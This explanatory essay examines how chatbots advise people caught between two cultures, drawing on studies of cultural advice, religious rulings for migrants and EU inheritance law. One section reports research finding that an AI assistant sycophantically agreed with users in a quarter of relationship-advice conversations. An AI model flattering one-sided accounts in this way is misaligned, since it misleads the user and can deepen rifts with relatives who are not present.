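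The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US about 63 of these situations. Participants said what they would do themselves and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. Indian and Brazilian participants were somewhat more willing to follow a preference than they thought was socially appropriate, while the reverse was true of Americans and South Africans.

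The most useful finding for the daughter is that people agreed least when they judged situations set in their own country. The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option. Borah and colleagues connect this finding with older research in which people notice more variety within their own group and rely on simpler pictures of others. If a chatbot tells the daughter what Indian families expect, its answer may sound most convincing to people who don't belong to one. Her aunts might well disagree about it.

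Models were poor at identifying which situations divided people. The best correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's answers was 0.24. Matching the majority is therefore a low standard, since a model can always pick the most popular answer without indicating that nearly half of the people asked would have done something else.

### Writing in a language or as a "native speaker"

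The daughter might try to get an Indian point of view by telling the chatbot to answer as a native Hindi speaker. Researchers often use this shortcut when they study culture in language models. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the shortcut with having the model write in the persona's native language.

The researchers gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. For each of 12 languages, the models answered translated questions in that language, and their answers were then translated into English. The models also answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language.

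One question was about a boyfriend who responds to any criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship and that he should not take it as an attack. When it wrote in English as a "native Korean speaker", it produced a much firmer message asking him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

In a separate task, the models had to choose confrontation, withdrawal or *redirection*, which includes finding a mediator, looking for a compromise or raising the matter in some other way. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% when playing a native speaker and 28.8% when writing in the other language. They chose redirection in 52.0%, 53.4% and 57.6% of cases respectively. The persona therefore changed the advice much less than switching languages did.

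With the persona, the advice also used more warm and friendly words, but it was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings, and less helpful for planning what to say and thinking through the consequences. The main pattern held with other wordings of the persona, and a second AI judge mostly agreed with the first about the style. But the differences in the recommended course of action were only a few percentage points. Also, nobody asked Korean or Turkish speakers which version they would give to a friend, so the study can't show that either is closer to real advice in those communities.

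Even so, this matters to people who write in one language and live among speakers of another. The cook from Chengdu might ask in Chinese how to deal with a colleague in Hamburg who keeps taking his knives. Because he writes in Chinese, his best language, the chatbot may be slightly more likely to suggest an indirect approach. If the colleague is blunt, a direct request such as "Please stop taking my knives" may work better.

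The daughter has the opposite problem. She writes to the chatbot in German but argues with her mother in Hindi. The study included German but not Hindi, so we can't tell from it how large the difference would be for her. She would probably do better to describe her mother than to request an Indian persona. The chatbot can learn more about Sunday from "She hates it when I discuss things with my father first" than from "native Hindi speaker."

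### What young migrants want from AI

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) held individual workshops with young migrants and interviewed AI practitioners, public-sector workers, policy experts and a social scientist. Both groups expected conversational AI to help migrants get to know the host culture before the move, explore their home culture, and align their identities in the two cultures.

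The last of these, a request for help living with two cultures, comes closest to the daughter's question, although she has never migrated. A chatbot that picks one culture and advises accordingly doesn't meet that request. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same participants, migrants in Finland, as seeing AI partly as a tool for self-reflection. The daughter could use a chatbot this way to find out why the thought of refusing makes her feel so guilty before she decides whether to refuse.

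These are hopes rather than results. Lee and colleagues also found two likely obstacles: cultural bias in the systems and a gap between what people expect and what they would get. A young person who hopes to explore her parents' culture but gets a superficial version of it could end up more distant from her parents.

### Cultural readings that the user can correct

The AI go-between that Xiao and Calvo propose would present a conflict between generations in terms of both autonomy and obligation, without treating either side as unhealthy. The user could correct any cultural reading, as with the Japanese "I'm fine". For example, the chatbot might suggest to the daughter that her mother, the nurse, sees the separate flat as a first step away from the family, and ask whether that sounds like her. The daughter might reply that her mother helped her choose the curtains and is just exhausted. The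 conversation could then turn to night carers, which the chatbot should probably have raised first.

This has an advantage over an unstated guess, since the daughter knows her mother and the chatbot doesn't. But she may still be wrong about her mother. Her view could also change between Friday evening and Sunday lunch, especially if bicultural people switch frames, as some of the disputed picture experiments suggested.

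Xiao and Calvo have a more basic worry about their own idea, which is that it could remove what they call "protective ambiguity", the things many families deliberately leave unsaid. Suppose the daughter says that work is very busy this spring, and her mother answers that she should eat properly. Both may understand that the daughter has refused and that her mother has accepted it. Because neither has said so, they can return to the subject in the summer without anyone going back on their word. If a chatbot restates the daughter's reply as "I have decided not to move in with you", the message is clearer but may start a quarrel.

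A system can also misread what someone left unsaid. The nurse's remark about eating might mean only that her daughter looks thin. Xiao and Calvo would therefore keep translating such hints optional and treat vagueness as a legitimate choice. This is sensible but hard to do, because a system that asks "Did you mean this as a refusal?" has already spelled out the hint, at least to the daughter.

Nobody has tested the design yet, and Xiao and Calvo note that a trial could appear successful because the system's general warmth made users feel better. They would compare the design with an equally supportive system that offered no cultural interpretation, and count it a success if people came to need it less and talked to each other more.

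### Messages between people who follow different norms

The daughter may ask the chatbot to draft or translate a message to send her mother before Sunday. The chatbot then also affects the mother, who has not chosen to use it.

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025), a position paper presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, approaches this through a thought experiment. A shipwreck separates two pairs of friends, with one friend from each pair on each of two islands, and they chat over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It understands nothing of life on land, but it learns how each pair talks and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates the friends on the far island. Then somebody from a third pair starts to type. The octopus has never listened to this pair, and if it replies in the other pairs' style, the newcomer will soon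 think that something is wrong.

The octopus stands for a language model, and each pair of friends for a culture. Saha and colleagues argue that developers can't solve the problem by teaching a model more cultures one by one, because there will always be another. Instead, a system should notice when a culture is unfamiliar, make clear what it does and doesn't understand, and learn the rest from the user with as few questions as possible. The daughter and her mother are rather like a third pair, because they talk in a mixture of German, Hindi and hospital slang that no other family uses in quite the same way.

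Saha and colleagues suggest measuring the first of these abilities by a model's uncertainty, using the standard formula for entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives each possible answer. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries, so if nobody has named a country, the model's uncertainty about which side to drive on should be about 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1. It should fall to zero once somebody names Kenya. When the researchers tried this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B with 25 everyday questions, its uncertainty fell as expected in 48% of cases for India and the United States, but only 24% for Iran.

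This measure works well for customs that everyone in a country follows. It works less well for family conflict, because the people in PACT disagreed most about their own countries. A model that became nearly certain how a daughter should refuse once the prompt mentioned India would score well by the standard used for driving, but it would serve her badly. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they deal mainly with factual culture and largely leave out values and norms.

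When a sender knows little about the recipient's norms of politeness, those norms are a natural place to start, because they largely determine how she will take the message. The man in Leeds who is writing to his mother-in-law in Osaka is in that position. But if he wants to turn down an invitation, a message that is courteous by her standards could leave him unsure whether he has turned it down. He needs the chatbot to tell him how she is likely to read it, and he should decide what he is agreeing to.

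Rank and closeness matter as well as country. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing assistants in East and Southeast Asia, treats both as factors in how to address somebody or apologise to them, and includes a category for duties towards parents. The nurse outranks her daughter in the family, but they are also close, so a very formal and respectful message might alarm the nurse more than a blunt one.

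An experiment by Kang, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication*, supports this concern. Sixteen pairs of Korean relatives, mostly a parent and a teenager, chatted through an app that reworded youth slang for the older person and standard Korean for the younger one. Each pair tried it with no rewording, with only the reworded message, and with both the reworded message and the original. On a five-point scale, they rated the quality of the conversation at 3.00 without rewording, 2.62 with the rewording alone and 3.53 with both versions visible. Some older participants said overly formal rewordings made their relatives sound unlike themselves, and others suspected a mistake but couldn't check what the person had written.

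All of these families shared one culture, and the trial was short, so its results are only suggestive for the nurse and her daughter. But they give some reason to send a translated message together with the original. If the Hindi sounds cold, the nurse can see from the German, which she reads well, that her daughter wrote something kinder. The two already have their own way of being polite to each other, and a draft that keeps to it is probably safer than one that follows either country's etiquette.

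### Coercion

The advice should be different if the daughter's parents want her to marry a man in Delhi and have taken her passport. Telling her to show respect and speak to an aunt first could do real harm, because it would warn the family that she intends to refuse. Naming both norms is little better if it leads her to compromise with people who are threatening her. She needs to know that forced marriage is a crime in Germany and how to reach a specialist helpline without her family noticing.

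PACT gives some support to the fear that deferring to custom would leave such a user on her own. It found that models followed the norm more often in South Asian and Middle Eastern settings. If they also did so with serious demands, a woman from one of those communities would get less help in refusing than a woman with English parents. But PACT did not test demands of this kind.

Xiao and Calvo accept that some distress comes from unequal power, which translation cannot fix. When parts of their system conflict, safety comes first, followed by expert review in high-stakes cases, then cultural fit, and finally the user's autonomy where several low-risk options remain. A missing passport would presumably count as a safety matter. But if the parents only threatened to stop paying her university fees, a system that did not classify this as a safety matter might treat the threat as part of the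 culture and give her wishes too little weight.

Knowing a custom still helps in these cases, as long as the chatbot doesn't defer to it. Many families arrange introductions and accept a refusal, and many of them would be appalled by what happened with the passport. A chatbot that knows this can tell the daughter that she isn't betraying her community by saying no. One that knows nothing about arranged marriage might treat an ordinary introduction as an emergency, and she would probably stop listening to it.

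### Estrangement

Autonomy-first advice can also do damage, and the user has to live with it, not the chatbot. If the daughter in the original story announces her decision as a boundary and refuses to discuss it, she keeps her flat but may lose her Sunday lunches, contact with her aunts and many of her only chances to speak Hindi. A user with many friends and no tie to her parents' community would lose less by following the same advice.

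An AI system advising on a family conflict gets only one side's account. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice on their own lives. An automatic classifier found *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also objected to Claude's advice more often in conversations about relationships, and sycophancy was more common when they did. Anthropic warns that endorsing a one-sided account can create or deepen a rift. If a daughter who is arguing with her mother about night shifts writes that her mother is controlling and has never respected her, a model that simply agrees could help turn the argument into one about her whole childhood.

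These figures cover all kinds of relationships, not just families with two cultures, and the transcripts don't show what people did afterwards. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in relationship advice was half as common in Claude Opus 4.7 as in its predecessor, after training on invented conversations of this kind. But a less sycophantic model could still give thoroughly individualist advice. It might challenge the daughter's account of her mother and then tell her to put herself first.

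Some people are better off away from their relatives, so the possibility of a rift is not always a reason to give in. But the chatbot should mention it before the daughter sends her message. It can't judge how likely a rift is from her surname or her mother's birthplace, so it could ask her, "What do you think will happen if you say no?" If she expects her mother to sulk for a few days, the chatbot can help her with the wording. If she says she is afraid to find out, it should stop drafting and ask whether she is safe.

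## Religious rulings for travellers and settlers

No written rule settles whether the nurse or her daughter should give way about the flat. But religious authorities have written rules for people who move, covering many questions of worship, food and money, much as legislators have for courts that must choose between two countries' laws. An early Jewish rule, a bishop's advice in fourth-century Milan and a European Muslim council's ruling of 1999 each set out what people should do when local practice differs from the practice they know. To apply such rules, a chatbot needs to know where a person is, how long they mean to stay and whose rulings they accept, as well as their religion.

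### The strict customs of both places

Jews in some towns of ancient Palestine worked on the morning before Passover, while those in other towns did not. The Torah doesn't forbid this work, so local custom decided. *Mishnayos Pesachim Perek 4 Mishnah 1*, part of a law collection that rabbis compiled around the year 200, rules that someone who travels between towns with different customs takes on the strict customs of both, so he rests that morning whichever way he is going. It adds that nobody should depart from local practice, because doing so causes quarrels.

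The two instructions can conflict, because a man from a town that rests will stand out if he sits idle in a town that works. The Talmud, the later record of rabbinic debate on the Mishnah, gives two solutions, both in Hadran's *Pesachim 51*, an annotated translation. Abaye, a Babylonian rabbi, applied the warning about quarrels only to travellers who arrive where people rest. His colleague Rava thought that resting would offend no one, because there are idle people in the market every day and passers-by would assume that the man had found no work.

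The same discussion covers Rabba bar bar Hana, who came to Babylonia from the Land of Israel and went on eating a kind of stomach fat that Jews there allowed but Babylonian Jews avoided. When two local scholars visited him, he hid it. Abaye defended his eating it by arguing that Babylonian Jews deferred to the Land of Israel, so its people did not have to follow Babylonian custom. Rav Ashi argued that a newcomer must adopt the stricter local custom only if he means to stay, and Rabba meant to go back.

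Rabba told his son, who lived in Babylonia, never to eat the fat, even in his father's presence. Rabba explained that he had seen a great rabbi, Yohanan, eat it and could rely on him, but his son had not. Father and son were therefore under different rules. Explanations differ on whether this was because of their plans or because of the authority each could claim.

Settling can also free a person from a former community's stricter customs. Rabbi Zeira moved from Babylonia to the Land of Israel and ate meat there that Babylonian custom prohibited. Ohr Somayach's *Chullin 16-22* gives Rav Ashi's explanation that Rabbi Zeira did not intend to return.

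### One festival day or two

Rabbis still decide how many days of a festival a visitor to Israel should keep by whether the visitor intends to return home. Before Jews had a fixed calendar, a court in Jerusalem declared the start of each month after witnesses reported seeing the new moon, and messengers carried the news. Communities too far away to hear in time kept two days of each festival to be safe. The fixed calendar removed the doubt, but the rabbis told these communities to continue their ancestors' custom. Observant Jews outside Israel therefore usually keep two days, while those in Israel keep one.

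Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Yom Tov Sheni (2)* sets out the main rulings on whether a Londoner who spends Passover in Jerusalem and then flies home should keep the second festival day observed in the diaspora. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century codifier, held that visitors who intend to return count as residents of the diaspora and keep both days, and most later authorities agree. Tzvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718), known as the Hakham Tzvi, held that the second day belongs to places outside Israel and not to the people who live there, so it doesn't apply to visitors in Israel. Shmuel Salant, a chief rabbi of Jerusalem, leaned towards Ashkenazi's view but didn't want to overturn common practice. He recommended "a day and a half", in which visitors avoid forbidden work on the second day but say the ordinary weekday prayers.

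Ashkenazi's rule depends only on where the person is, while Karo's also depends on what they intend, and people are often unsure of their own intentions. Some authorities have therefore looked for outward signs. One early view was that a man who moves abroad with his wife and children can't be planning to come back. Moshe Feinstein replied in the twentieth century that travel had become too easy for such a move to prove much. The *Arukh Ha-Shulchan*, a nineteenth-century code, suggests that more than twelve months in a place make someone a resident, and Shlomo Zalman Auerbach counted as a resident anyone who spends all three pilgrimage festivals in Israel. In the seventeenth century, Yaakov Hagiz ruled that an unmarried student should keep one day, because he might meet a wife and stay.

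Peninei Halakha, a modern code, lets more visitors keep one festival day than Karo does. Its *A Diaspora Resident on a Visit or Extended Stay to Eretz Yisrael* tells students who come for a full academic year to keep one day, even if they have definite plans to leave. Visitors who come for up to half a year normally keep two, but they keep one if they have parents or children living in Israel, or own a flat there that they use on their visits. All of them keep two days when abroad. The code also cites an older ruling that a person who alternates years between Israel and elsewhere counts as a resident of each place while there. A chatbot that stored "diaspora" as a fixed fact about this user would be wrong during the years they spend in Israel.

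Suppose a student from Manchester is spending a full academic year at a seminary in Jerusalem and asks a chatbot whether she can take a bus on the second day of Shavuot, a festival in early summer. Peninei Halakha's reasoning implies that she can, because she counts as a local. The *Magen Avraham*, a seventeenth-century commentary, would have her keep both days even if she were staying for two or three years. Joseph Soloveitchik and Aharon Lichtenstein, two leading modern Orthodox rabbis, told students who intend to return to avoid forbidden work on the second day, which rules out the bus. The Jewish Press mentions another view, in which it matters whether her parents support her financially. It also reports a ruling that a visitor who decides during the second day to stay in Israel for good may stop observing it at once, so the right answer could change during the day.

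An Israeli visiting London also generally avoids forbidden work on the second day of a festival, as he would wherever there is a Jewish community, to prevent quarrels, even though he will soon go home. He wears festival clothes but says his weekday prayers quietly. The Talmud passage on Sefaria forbids work on that day in settled areas but allows it in the desert, where there is nobody to quarrel with. Feinstein let such a visitor switch on a light in private, since anyone who noticed would assume it was on a timer. A chatbot would need to know who else is in the house to advise him well.

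### Ambrose's advice to Monica

Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, gave travellers a simpler rule. Augustine's mother, Monica, followed her son from North Africa to Milan and found that Christians there, unlike those in her home town, didn't fast on Saturdays. This troubled her, so Augustine asked Ambrose about it on her behalf. Augustine reports the reply in *Letter 54*, written around 400. Ambrose fasted on Saturdays in Rome but not in Milan, and he advised following the custom of whatever church one comes to, to avoid giving or taking offence.

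Under this rule, Monica would eat on Saturdays in Milan whether she planned to stay for a month or for life, and by the same principle she would fast again once she got home. Augustine's main reason is fellowship. He argues that a visitor who won't join a Thursday fast in Lent because nobody keeps it at home is in effect claiming that his own custom is better, and can't support that claim from scripture or from the practice of the whole church. Augustine is equally critical of a traveller who comes home and scolds his own church for not doing what he saw abroad.

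He limits the advice by sorting practices into three classes. If scripture settles a question, Christians must do what it says and can argue only about what the text means. If the whole church follows the same practice, he thinks it would be madness to debate whether to comply. Ambrose's rule applies only to the remaining practices, which vary from place to place and harm neither faith nor morals. The rule is limited in this way because its purpose is to keep the peace, which is a good enough reason to skip a fast that God has not commanded, but not to do something a Christian believes God has forbidden.

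Deciding which class a practice belongs to takes some knowledge. In *Letter 36*, Augustine finds no rule in the New Testament about which days to fast on, but he treats Sunday differently from Saturday. He says that regular fasting on Sunday would cause grave offence, especially since the Manichaeans, whom he regarded as heretics, had made it a duty. When a congregation is divided, a person needs to know which authority to follow as well as which town they are in. Near the end of the letter, Augustine notes that a single church in Africa can have some members who fast on Saturdays and others who don't, and he advises his correspondent, a priest, to follow his own bishop.

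"Do as the locals do" is often good advice about table manners. Whether a chatbot can give the same advice on religious questions depends on what the user regards as settled. A Muslim who asks about wine at an office dinner in Hamburg may have no doubt about whether to drink it and want help declining politely. Interest on loans is a harder case, because Muslim jurists widely regard it as forbidden by the Quran, but people in most of Europe usually pay it when they buy a home.

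### A mortgage in Europe

In the 1990s, scholars such as Taha Jabir al-Alwani and Yusuf al-Qaradawi developed *fiqh al-aqalliyyat*, the jurisprudence of Muslim minorities. They argued that classical jurists had written mostly for Muslims under Muslim rule and hadn't foreseen the needs of Muslims who live permanently as a minority. To meet these needs, scholars could draw on any of the established schools of law. The four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) recognise one another as valid but rule differently on many points.

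The best-known product of this approach is a *fatwa*, or legal opinion, on mortgages. The European Council for Fatwa and Research, which al-Qaradawi headed, issued it in October 1999, and the Muslim Association of Canada's *Is It Permissible to Buy a House in a Non-Muslim Country* (2022) reproduces it. The Council confirms that bank interest is usury and a major sin. It urges Muslims to look for Islamic forms of finance, set up their own building companies and negotiate instalment sales with European banks. If none of these options is available, it sees no harm in an ordinary mortgage on three conditions. The house must be for the buyer and their household, the buyer must not have another house, and they must have no spare assets that would pay for one by other means.

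Its first argument starts from the accepted rule that extreme necessity makes forbidden things lawful. A family with a rented flat is hardly in extreme necessity, but the Council adds that jurists can treat a *need*, something a person could manage without but only with hardship, in the same way as a necessity. Tenants pay for years without owning anything, and a landlord may evict them when the family grows or their income stops. Owners can also live near a mosque and adapt the house to their religious life. The Council then limits the permission, because what necessity allows should extend only as far as the necessity itself.

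The second argument is that different contract rules apply in non-Muslim lands. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, and some other early jurists allowed Muslims there to make otherwise invalid contracts, including ones with interest. Critics object that the Hanafis allowed this only when the Muslim gains from the deal, and a borrower pays interest. The Council answers that the earliest Hanafi authorities set no such condition, and that the buyer does gain, since he ends up with a house for payments that are often no higher than rent. In case this answer fails, the Council also argues from need. It says that the Quran is mainly concerned with taking interest, that paying interest is forbidden only because it can lead to that sin, and that need is enough to lift a secondary prohibition like this.

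Other scholars disagreed. Al-Sawi (2001) wrote an 85-page reply to the ruling, *A Polite Reconsideration of the Fatwa Permitting Interest-Based Mortgages for Buying Homes*, but insisted that the dispute was scholarly and not partisan. An Arabic answer, reposted on a blog as *Is it permissible to take out a mortgage?* (2015), is much blunter and accuses the Council of attributing to the Hanafis something they never taught.

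One could accept these objections and still support a jurisprudence of minorities that reaches stricter conclusions. The Syrian scholar Muhammad Said Ramadan al-Buti, however, rejected the project itself and warned that it would divide Islam. Such critics argue that the rules on necessity and hardship apply to Muslims everywhere, so a separate body of law for the West is either unnecessary or a way of relaxing duties that bind everyone else. Defenders reply that the same rule can give different results in different circumstances, and that a Muslim in Hamburg can't bring in an Islamic banking system by voting. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well for the argument from need, but less well for the Hanafi argument, which makes the country itself a reason for the exception.

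The disagreement affects which facts a chatbot would need. Suppose a bus driver from Lahore who rents in Hamburg asks whether he may take out a mortgage. If he accepts the Council's authority, the chatbot has to find out whether he could get Islamic finance, what savings he has, and whether he owns another house. Many migrants keep a house in the country they left, and on a literal reading of the fatwa, a family house in Lahore would rule him out. If he follows a scholar who rejects the fatwa, these details may not matter.

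Even people who know the ruling can be unsure whether it covers them. In e-Marefa's *Financing house purchase in the west*, a man in Toronto says that rent takes a large part of his income and a mortgage would cost less, but admits that buying would be a matter of comfort or convenience, not extreme necessity. His case would be stronger under IslamOnline's *getting a conventional mortgage for a short period of time*, which treats a need shared by most Muslim families in a country like a necessity for each of them. Knowing which mosque he attends would not help much either. *A Fatwa and Its Dialectics* (Shaviṭ, 2019) studied three Islamic centres in Stockholm and found conflicting opinions about the fatwa among both imams and worshippers.

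### Which school does a chatbot follow?

Authorities also differ over when a journey ends, which affects daily worship because Muslims may shorten some prayers from four units to two while travelling. IslamQA's *Commuting between cities of work and residence* answers a man who works 250 kilometres from his family from Monday to Friday and keeps a flat there. It says that, by the majority view, a place becomes a residence once a person intends to stay for more than four days, so he has two homes and can't shorten his prayers in either. The Hanafi school sets the threshold at fifteen days, and by that basic rule he might count as a traveller throughout the working week. Both rules depend on how long he intends to stay, not on whether he intends to return.

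If a user doesn't name a school of Islamic law, a chatbot that gives a single ruling has to pick a school. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested which school 26 models would pick, using 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic that asked for "the ruling" on a topic without naming a school. Each of the four options was correct for a different Sunni school, so a model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time.

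Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi one in 32% to 33% of cases. After correcting for the number of models tested, the researchers report a significant lean only for Claude Opus 4.5. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's result, since 35.6% of 800 answers is far more than chance would produce. Some models probably favour one school, but not all the same one. A Maliki user could therefore get a Hanbali ruling from one chatbot and a Hanafi ruling from another, with no sign in either answer that his own school disagrees.

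The test allowed only a single letter as an answer, whereas in conversation a chatbot can describe several positions. The developers of Ansari, an Islamic assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations, instruct it to describe several positions and not to declare one legitimate position correct. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Ansari*, report that it still leans towards the Shafi'i school on the same measure. This may be partly because the single-letter format prevents Ansari from following those instructions. Naming a school in the question helps, but Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes still gave another school's ruling.

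Asking "Which school do you follow?" will not always work either. Some Muslims follow none in particular, and MuslimMatters (2025) notes that respected bodies, including the European Council, don't always keep to one school in their rulings. The bus driver could probably answer "Whose rulings do you usually go by?" more easily, even if he goes by his brother-in-law's imam. If he doesn't know, the chatbot can give a scoped answer that names the Council, lists its conditions and says that other scholars reject the ruling.

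## How European inheritance law treats a person with ties to two countries

When someone with ties to two countries dies, the heirs can't choose which country's law divides the estate the way the bus driver from Lahore can choose whose ruling on mortgages to follow. A court or notary decides, and the heirs must accept the result. Lawyers call a case like this a *conflict of laws*, and the rules for resolving it often lead a court to apply foreign law. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's legal information site, Belgian judges often have to do so, and they must interpret the foreign law as its home country does. They apply Belgian law instead only if they clearly can't establish the foreign law in time.

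Each EU country used to have its own rules for deciding which law governed an inheritance, and Belgium's could apply one law to land and buildings and another to everything else. *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called the Succession Regulation, replaced these rules for people who died on or after 17 August 2015 in every member state except Denmark and Ireland. One law now normally covers everything the person owned, and it can be the law of a country outside the EU.

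Suppose a tram driver leaves Tangier for Brussels at 25 and dies there at 70. He is a widower with Moroccan and Belgian nationality, and he leaves a son and a daughter who grew up in Belgium. After debts, his estate is worth €300,000, of which €240,000 is a flat and savings in Brussels and €60,000 is a small flat in Tangier.

### Where did he live?

If he made no choice of law, Article 21 applies the law of the country where he had his *habitual residence* when he died. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Regulation, authorities should consider the person's life as a whole in the years before death, including how long, how regularly and why the person stayed in the country. A registered address alone is therefore not enough. After 45 years of work and family life in Brussels, the tram driver was clearly resident in Belgium, so Belgian law would govern the whole estate,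 including the flat in Tangier.

Recital 24 covers less clear cases. Someone who goes abroad to work, even for a long time, may still be habitually resident in the country they left if their family and social life stayed there. Suppose a colleague drove the same trams for 20 years, rented a room, and spent every holiday with his wife and children in Tangier. An authority could find that he was habitually resident in Morocco, even though his address, employer and bank were Belgian.

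The same recital covers people who alternate between two countries. If the tram driver had spent his winters in Tangier and his summers in Brussels after he retired, an authority could also consider his nationality or the location of his main assets. He held both nationalities, so that factor would not help, but most of his property was in Brussels, which would point to Belgium.

Habitual residence can give an odd result when somebody has just moved. Article 21 therefore has an exception for a person who was "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. If the tram driver had moved to Tangier for good three months before he died, a court might still apply Belgian law. But under recital 25, authorities can't use this exception just because habitual residence is hard to determine.

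### Can a person have two habitual residences?

Someone who spends half of each year in each country could reasonably say they live in both. In *E.E.* (C-80/19), the Lithuanian Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Regulation allows a person to live in two countries. According to *CJEU on the deceased’s habitual residence* (Bumbaca, 2020), a Lithuanian woman moved with her son to Germany to live with her husband, made a will in Lithuania, and later died in Germany. She still owned a flat in Lithuania, but a notary there refused to deal with the inheritance on the ground that she had lived in Germany.

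On 16 July 2020, the Court ruled that a deceased person can have only one habitual residence under the Regulation. It reasoned that any other reading would break up the estate (Lehmann 2020, *The Court of Justice on the Succession Regulation*). Two residences could mean two laws, which might name different heirs. The same question arose in *IB*, a divorce case about a husband who divided his life between two countries (Pacula 2021, *AG Campos Sánchez-Bordona on multiple places of (habitual) residence*). Later in 2021, the Court ruled that a spouse, too, can have only one habitual residence.

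In a companion comment to Lehmann's, Santaló Goris (2020) reads the *E.E.* ruling as setting the order in which authorities should consider the facts. They start with how long the person stayed and why, and turn to nationality and the location of assets only if those facts are inconclusive. A chatbot that guesses from a surname or a language starts with the kind of evidence a court would consider last, if at all.

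### Choosing a law

The tram driver could have removed most of the doubt by choosing Moroccan law. Article 22 allows people to choose the law of a country whose nationality they hold at the time of the choice or at death, and someone with several nationalities can pick any of them. He would have had to make the choice in a will or an inheritance agreement, though not necessarily explicitly. Under Recital 39, a will can show the choice by referring to specific provisions of the national law, so a clause leaving his son "the double share under the Moroccan Family Code" might be enough.

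According to recital 38, the choice is limited by nationality to ensure a real connection with the chosen law and to stop people from picking a law just to deprive relatives of a *reserved share*, the part of an estate that many European laws guarantee to children. But the limit also excludes people who are attached to a country but aren't its nationals. If the tram driver had held only Belgian nationality, he could not have chosen Moroccan law, however closely he followed Moroccan custom.

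People also cannot choose Islamic law as such. Carlier and Henricot (2011), in *Belgique, de l’exception d’ordre public aux accomodements réciproques ?*, pointed out that Muslims in Belgium could have the law of their religion applied only through their national law. They asked why a Moroccan could benefit from this when a Belgian-Moroccan could not, and thought most people would find the difference hard to understand. Article 22 has since given dual nationals this option for inheritance, but a Belgian convert still doesn't have it.

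Religion can still matter under the chosen law. Indian inheritance law differs for Hindus, Muslims and Christians, and under Article 37 a European court would use India's own rules to decide which system applies. If the nurse in Hamburg chose Indian law, her children's shares could depend on her religion. Her daughter couldn't choose Indian law for her own estate if she has only a German passport.

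### Asking the people of Rome

Lawyers call such a choice a *professio iuris*, or declaration of law, and the practice is much older than the EU. In the kingdoms that followed the western Roman Empire, a person's law often depended on which people they belonged to, so Franks, Lombards and Romans in the same town could live under different laws. Agobard, archbishop of Lyon in the early ninth century, complained that five men might sit together and each live under a different law.

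In 824, Lothar I, co-emperor with his father, Louis the Pious, issued a constitution for Rome after violence between factions in the city. One clause ordered officials to ask all the people of Rome which law they wished to live by. Each person would then be bound by the law they had declared and answer for offences against it.

Historians disagree about how free these answers were. In later Italian charters, people often said they lived by Lombard or Frankish law "by my nation", which suggests they were reporting their descent more than making a choice. Some people did not answer for themselves. Under a law of the eighth-century Lombard king Liutprand, a Lombard woman who married a Roman man became Roman, and their children lived by his law. Another of Liutprand's laws let the parties to an agreement depart from their own law if both consented, but not on inheritance, perhaps because the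 heirs had no say in the agreement.

### What the son and daughter would receive

Belgian law gives children equal shares. Under the Moroccan Family Code, a son receives twice as much as a daughter. The €300,000 could therefore go to the tram driver's children in several ways:

| What the tram driver did | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Made no will and no choice of law | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Chose Moroccan law, and the court applies it | €200,000 | €100,000 |
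| Chose Moroccan law, and the court refuses the unequal shares | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Kept Belgian law and left two-thirds to his son by will | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Kept Belgian law and left his daughter the minimum | €225,000 | €75,000 |

The last two rows follow from a 2018 change in Belgian law, which now reserves half of an estate for the children (a quarter each in this case) and lets a parent leave the other half to anyone. The tram driver can therefore favour his son without relying on Moroccan law. Moroccan law would give him less freedom in one respect, since it allows a bequest to an heir only if the other heirs agree.

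Morocco is revising its Family Code, but the inheritance shares look unlikely to change. On 25 November 2026 the justice minister, Abdellatif Ouahbi, told a parliamentary committee that the amendments would not touch inheritance or any definitive religious ruling, but that other points were still in dispute, according to a Moroccan news report, Hespress' *وهبي* (2026). Hespress also reported that two weeks earlier the majority groups in the lower house had urged the government to produce the revised code soon. Proposals from December 2024 would make it easier for parents to even out the shares in advance by giving property to their daughters during the parents' lifetime.

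The flat in Tangier complicates all of these figures because the Regulation doesn't bind Moroccan authorities. The Moroccan Family Code applies to Moroccans even if they have another nationality, so an authority in Tangier would probably divide the flat two to one whatever the tram driver had written in Brussels, giving the son €40,000 and the daughter €20,000. If a Belgian notary then split the rest equally, the son would end up with €160,000 and the daughter with €140,000.

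Carlier and Henricot describe a similar mismatch in marriage. Belgian registrars disregard the Moroccan rule that a Muslim woman may not marry a non-Muslim man, and Morocco doesn't recognise the resulting marriage.

### When a court refuses the foreign rule

Under Article 35, a court can refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with its own country's *public policy*, meaning the principles the country treats as fundamental. A court might well refuse, for example, to apply a rule that gives daughters half as much as sons.

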